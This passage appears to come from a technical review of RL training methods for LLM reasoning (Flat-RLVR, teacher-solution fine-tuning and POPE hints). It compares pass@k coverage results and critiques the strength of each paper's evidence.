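Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, kept the reward unchanged but changed how training updates the weights. At regular intervals, their method shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts the objective most, computes the update there, then applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that keep working when the weights change slightly. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method also slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct traces, and they measured a smaller gap during training.

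For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they counted losses and gains separately, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Share of problems | GRPO | Flat-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| Lost through training | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gained through training | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Never solved | 30.6% | 29.7% |

Standard GRPO reduced coverage by 0.9 points, while the new method increased it by 3.5. Of this 4.4-point difference, 3.5 points came from losing fewer problems and 0.9 from gaining more. Three of the benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so one AIME problem changes the average by about 0.7 points. The evidence that the method preserves what the model could already solve is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps the model solve new problems.

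Other tests gave similar results. Across two small models and three algorithms, average pass@256 rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points in all six comparisons, though with only three runs each, the confidence intervals usually overlapped. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, pass@256 was 91.5% before training, 85.6% after GRPO and 89.6% after Flat-GRPO. Flat-GRPO therefore prevented about two thirds of the loss but did not raise pass@256 above its level before training.

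Flat-GRPO may have kept coverage higher partly by learning less. Its single-attempt accuracy on MBPP reached 54.5%, compared with 56.7% for GRPO, and coverage tends to shrink as training continues. Kim and colleagues kept the training setup the same for both methods, but ruling this out would require comparing Flat-GRPO with an earlier GRPO checkpoint of equal accuracy. Even so, their results and the penalty test on Lean proofs are good evidence that the algorithm causes much of the narrowing, because neither change gave the model new information about how to solve the problems.

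### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and selected problems that it solved rarely or never. They had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of these, trained the first model to imitate them, and then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models, most of them already fine-tuned.

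With the method, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. By the paper's count, 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models left unsolved became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so 38 problems that the starting models could solve must have become unsolved.

Some of the numbers look doubtful, though. The count includes 86 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't solve before training, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53. Qwen3-8B solved just 12.2% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem, whereas the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 35.5% with a single attempt in the *e3* experiments. A short token limit or a strict answer format could explain such low scores and part of the gain. Ordinary RLVR also beat the full method at pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks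 used for Qwen3-8B.

Another reason the results on training problems are ambiguous is that the model may have memorised many of the teacher's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became able to solve 77 of 113 previously unsolved training problems, but the teacher had supplied solutions to 60 unsolved problems over the three rounds. The gains on test problems are better evidence.

Even if those gains are real, we can't tell how much the teacher, the choice of problems and reinforcement learning each contributed, because Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method. Separating these effects would require one run that only imitates the teacher's solutions and another that uses the same sequence of problems without a teacher.

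### Part of a solution as a hint

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, did run controls of this kind. They collected 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts contained the problem, this opening and an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained only the problem. They never trained the model to imitate the human text, and they gave it no hints at test time.

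They first tried changing only the algorithm. With a bonus for varied token choices and looser clipping, the model solved about as many hard problems as with ordinary GRPO, but its output became increasingly random. Rewarding pass@k directly did worse. These failures are compatible with the results on Lean proofs, because the starting model there could already prove 80% of the training theorems within 32 attempts, so training had rare successes to reinforce.

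The main comparison used hints or human solutions in different ways:

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 48.1% |
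| Imitation of hints plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 50.9% |

Training the model to imitate the human solutions helped far less than reinforcement learning with hints, and lowered its score on HMMT. A model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning solved practically no more hard problems than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. So the human solutions were useful mainly for getting the model to a point where its own attempts could succeed.

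But ordinary reinforcement learning, with no outside help, produced 25.5 of the 35.1 points gained at pass@16 on the hard problems. These problems were not quite impossible for the starting model, which solved them in 0.57% of attempts when tested again. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. The models were also trained on the hard problems, so they could have memorised some answers. On the two held-out competitions, pass@16 was higher with hints than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 3.7 points on HMMT and 1.2 on AIME 2025.

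Hints made a larger difference when the training set also contained easy problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, adding 1,000 easy problems cut accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. With hints, accuracy stayed at 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from the easy problems. The choice of training problems can therefore narrow a model's abilities even when the algorithm and base model stay the same.

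A further experiment examined how the model learned to solve problems without the hints, which were partial solutions. By default, the model often restated the hint in its own words. When the instructions told it not to repeat or refer to the hint, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them. Qu and colleagues think restating the hints taught the model to reach similar intermediate points by itself. One could test whether those points were new to the model by giving the starting model thousands of attempts at each hard problem and checking whether any reached the same idea.
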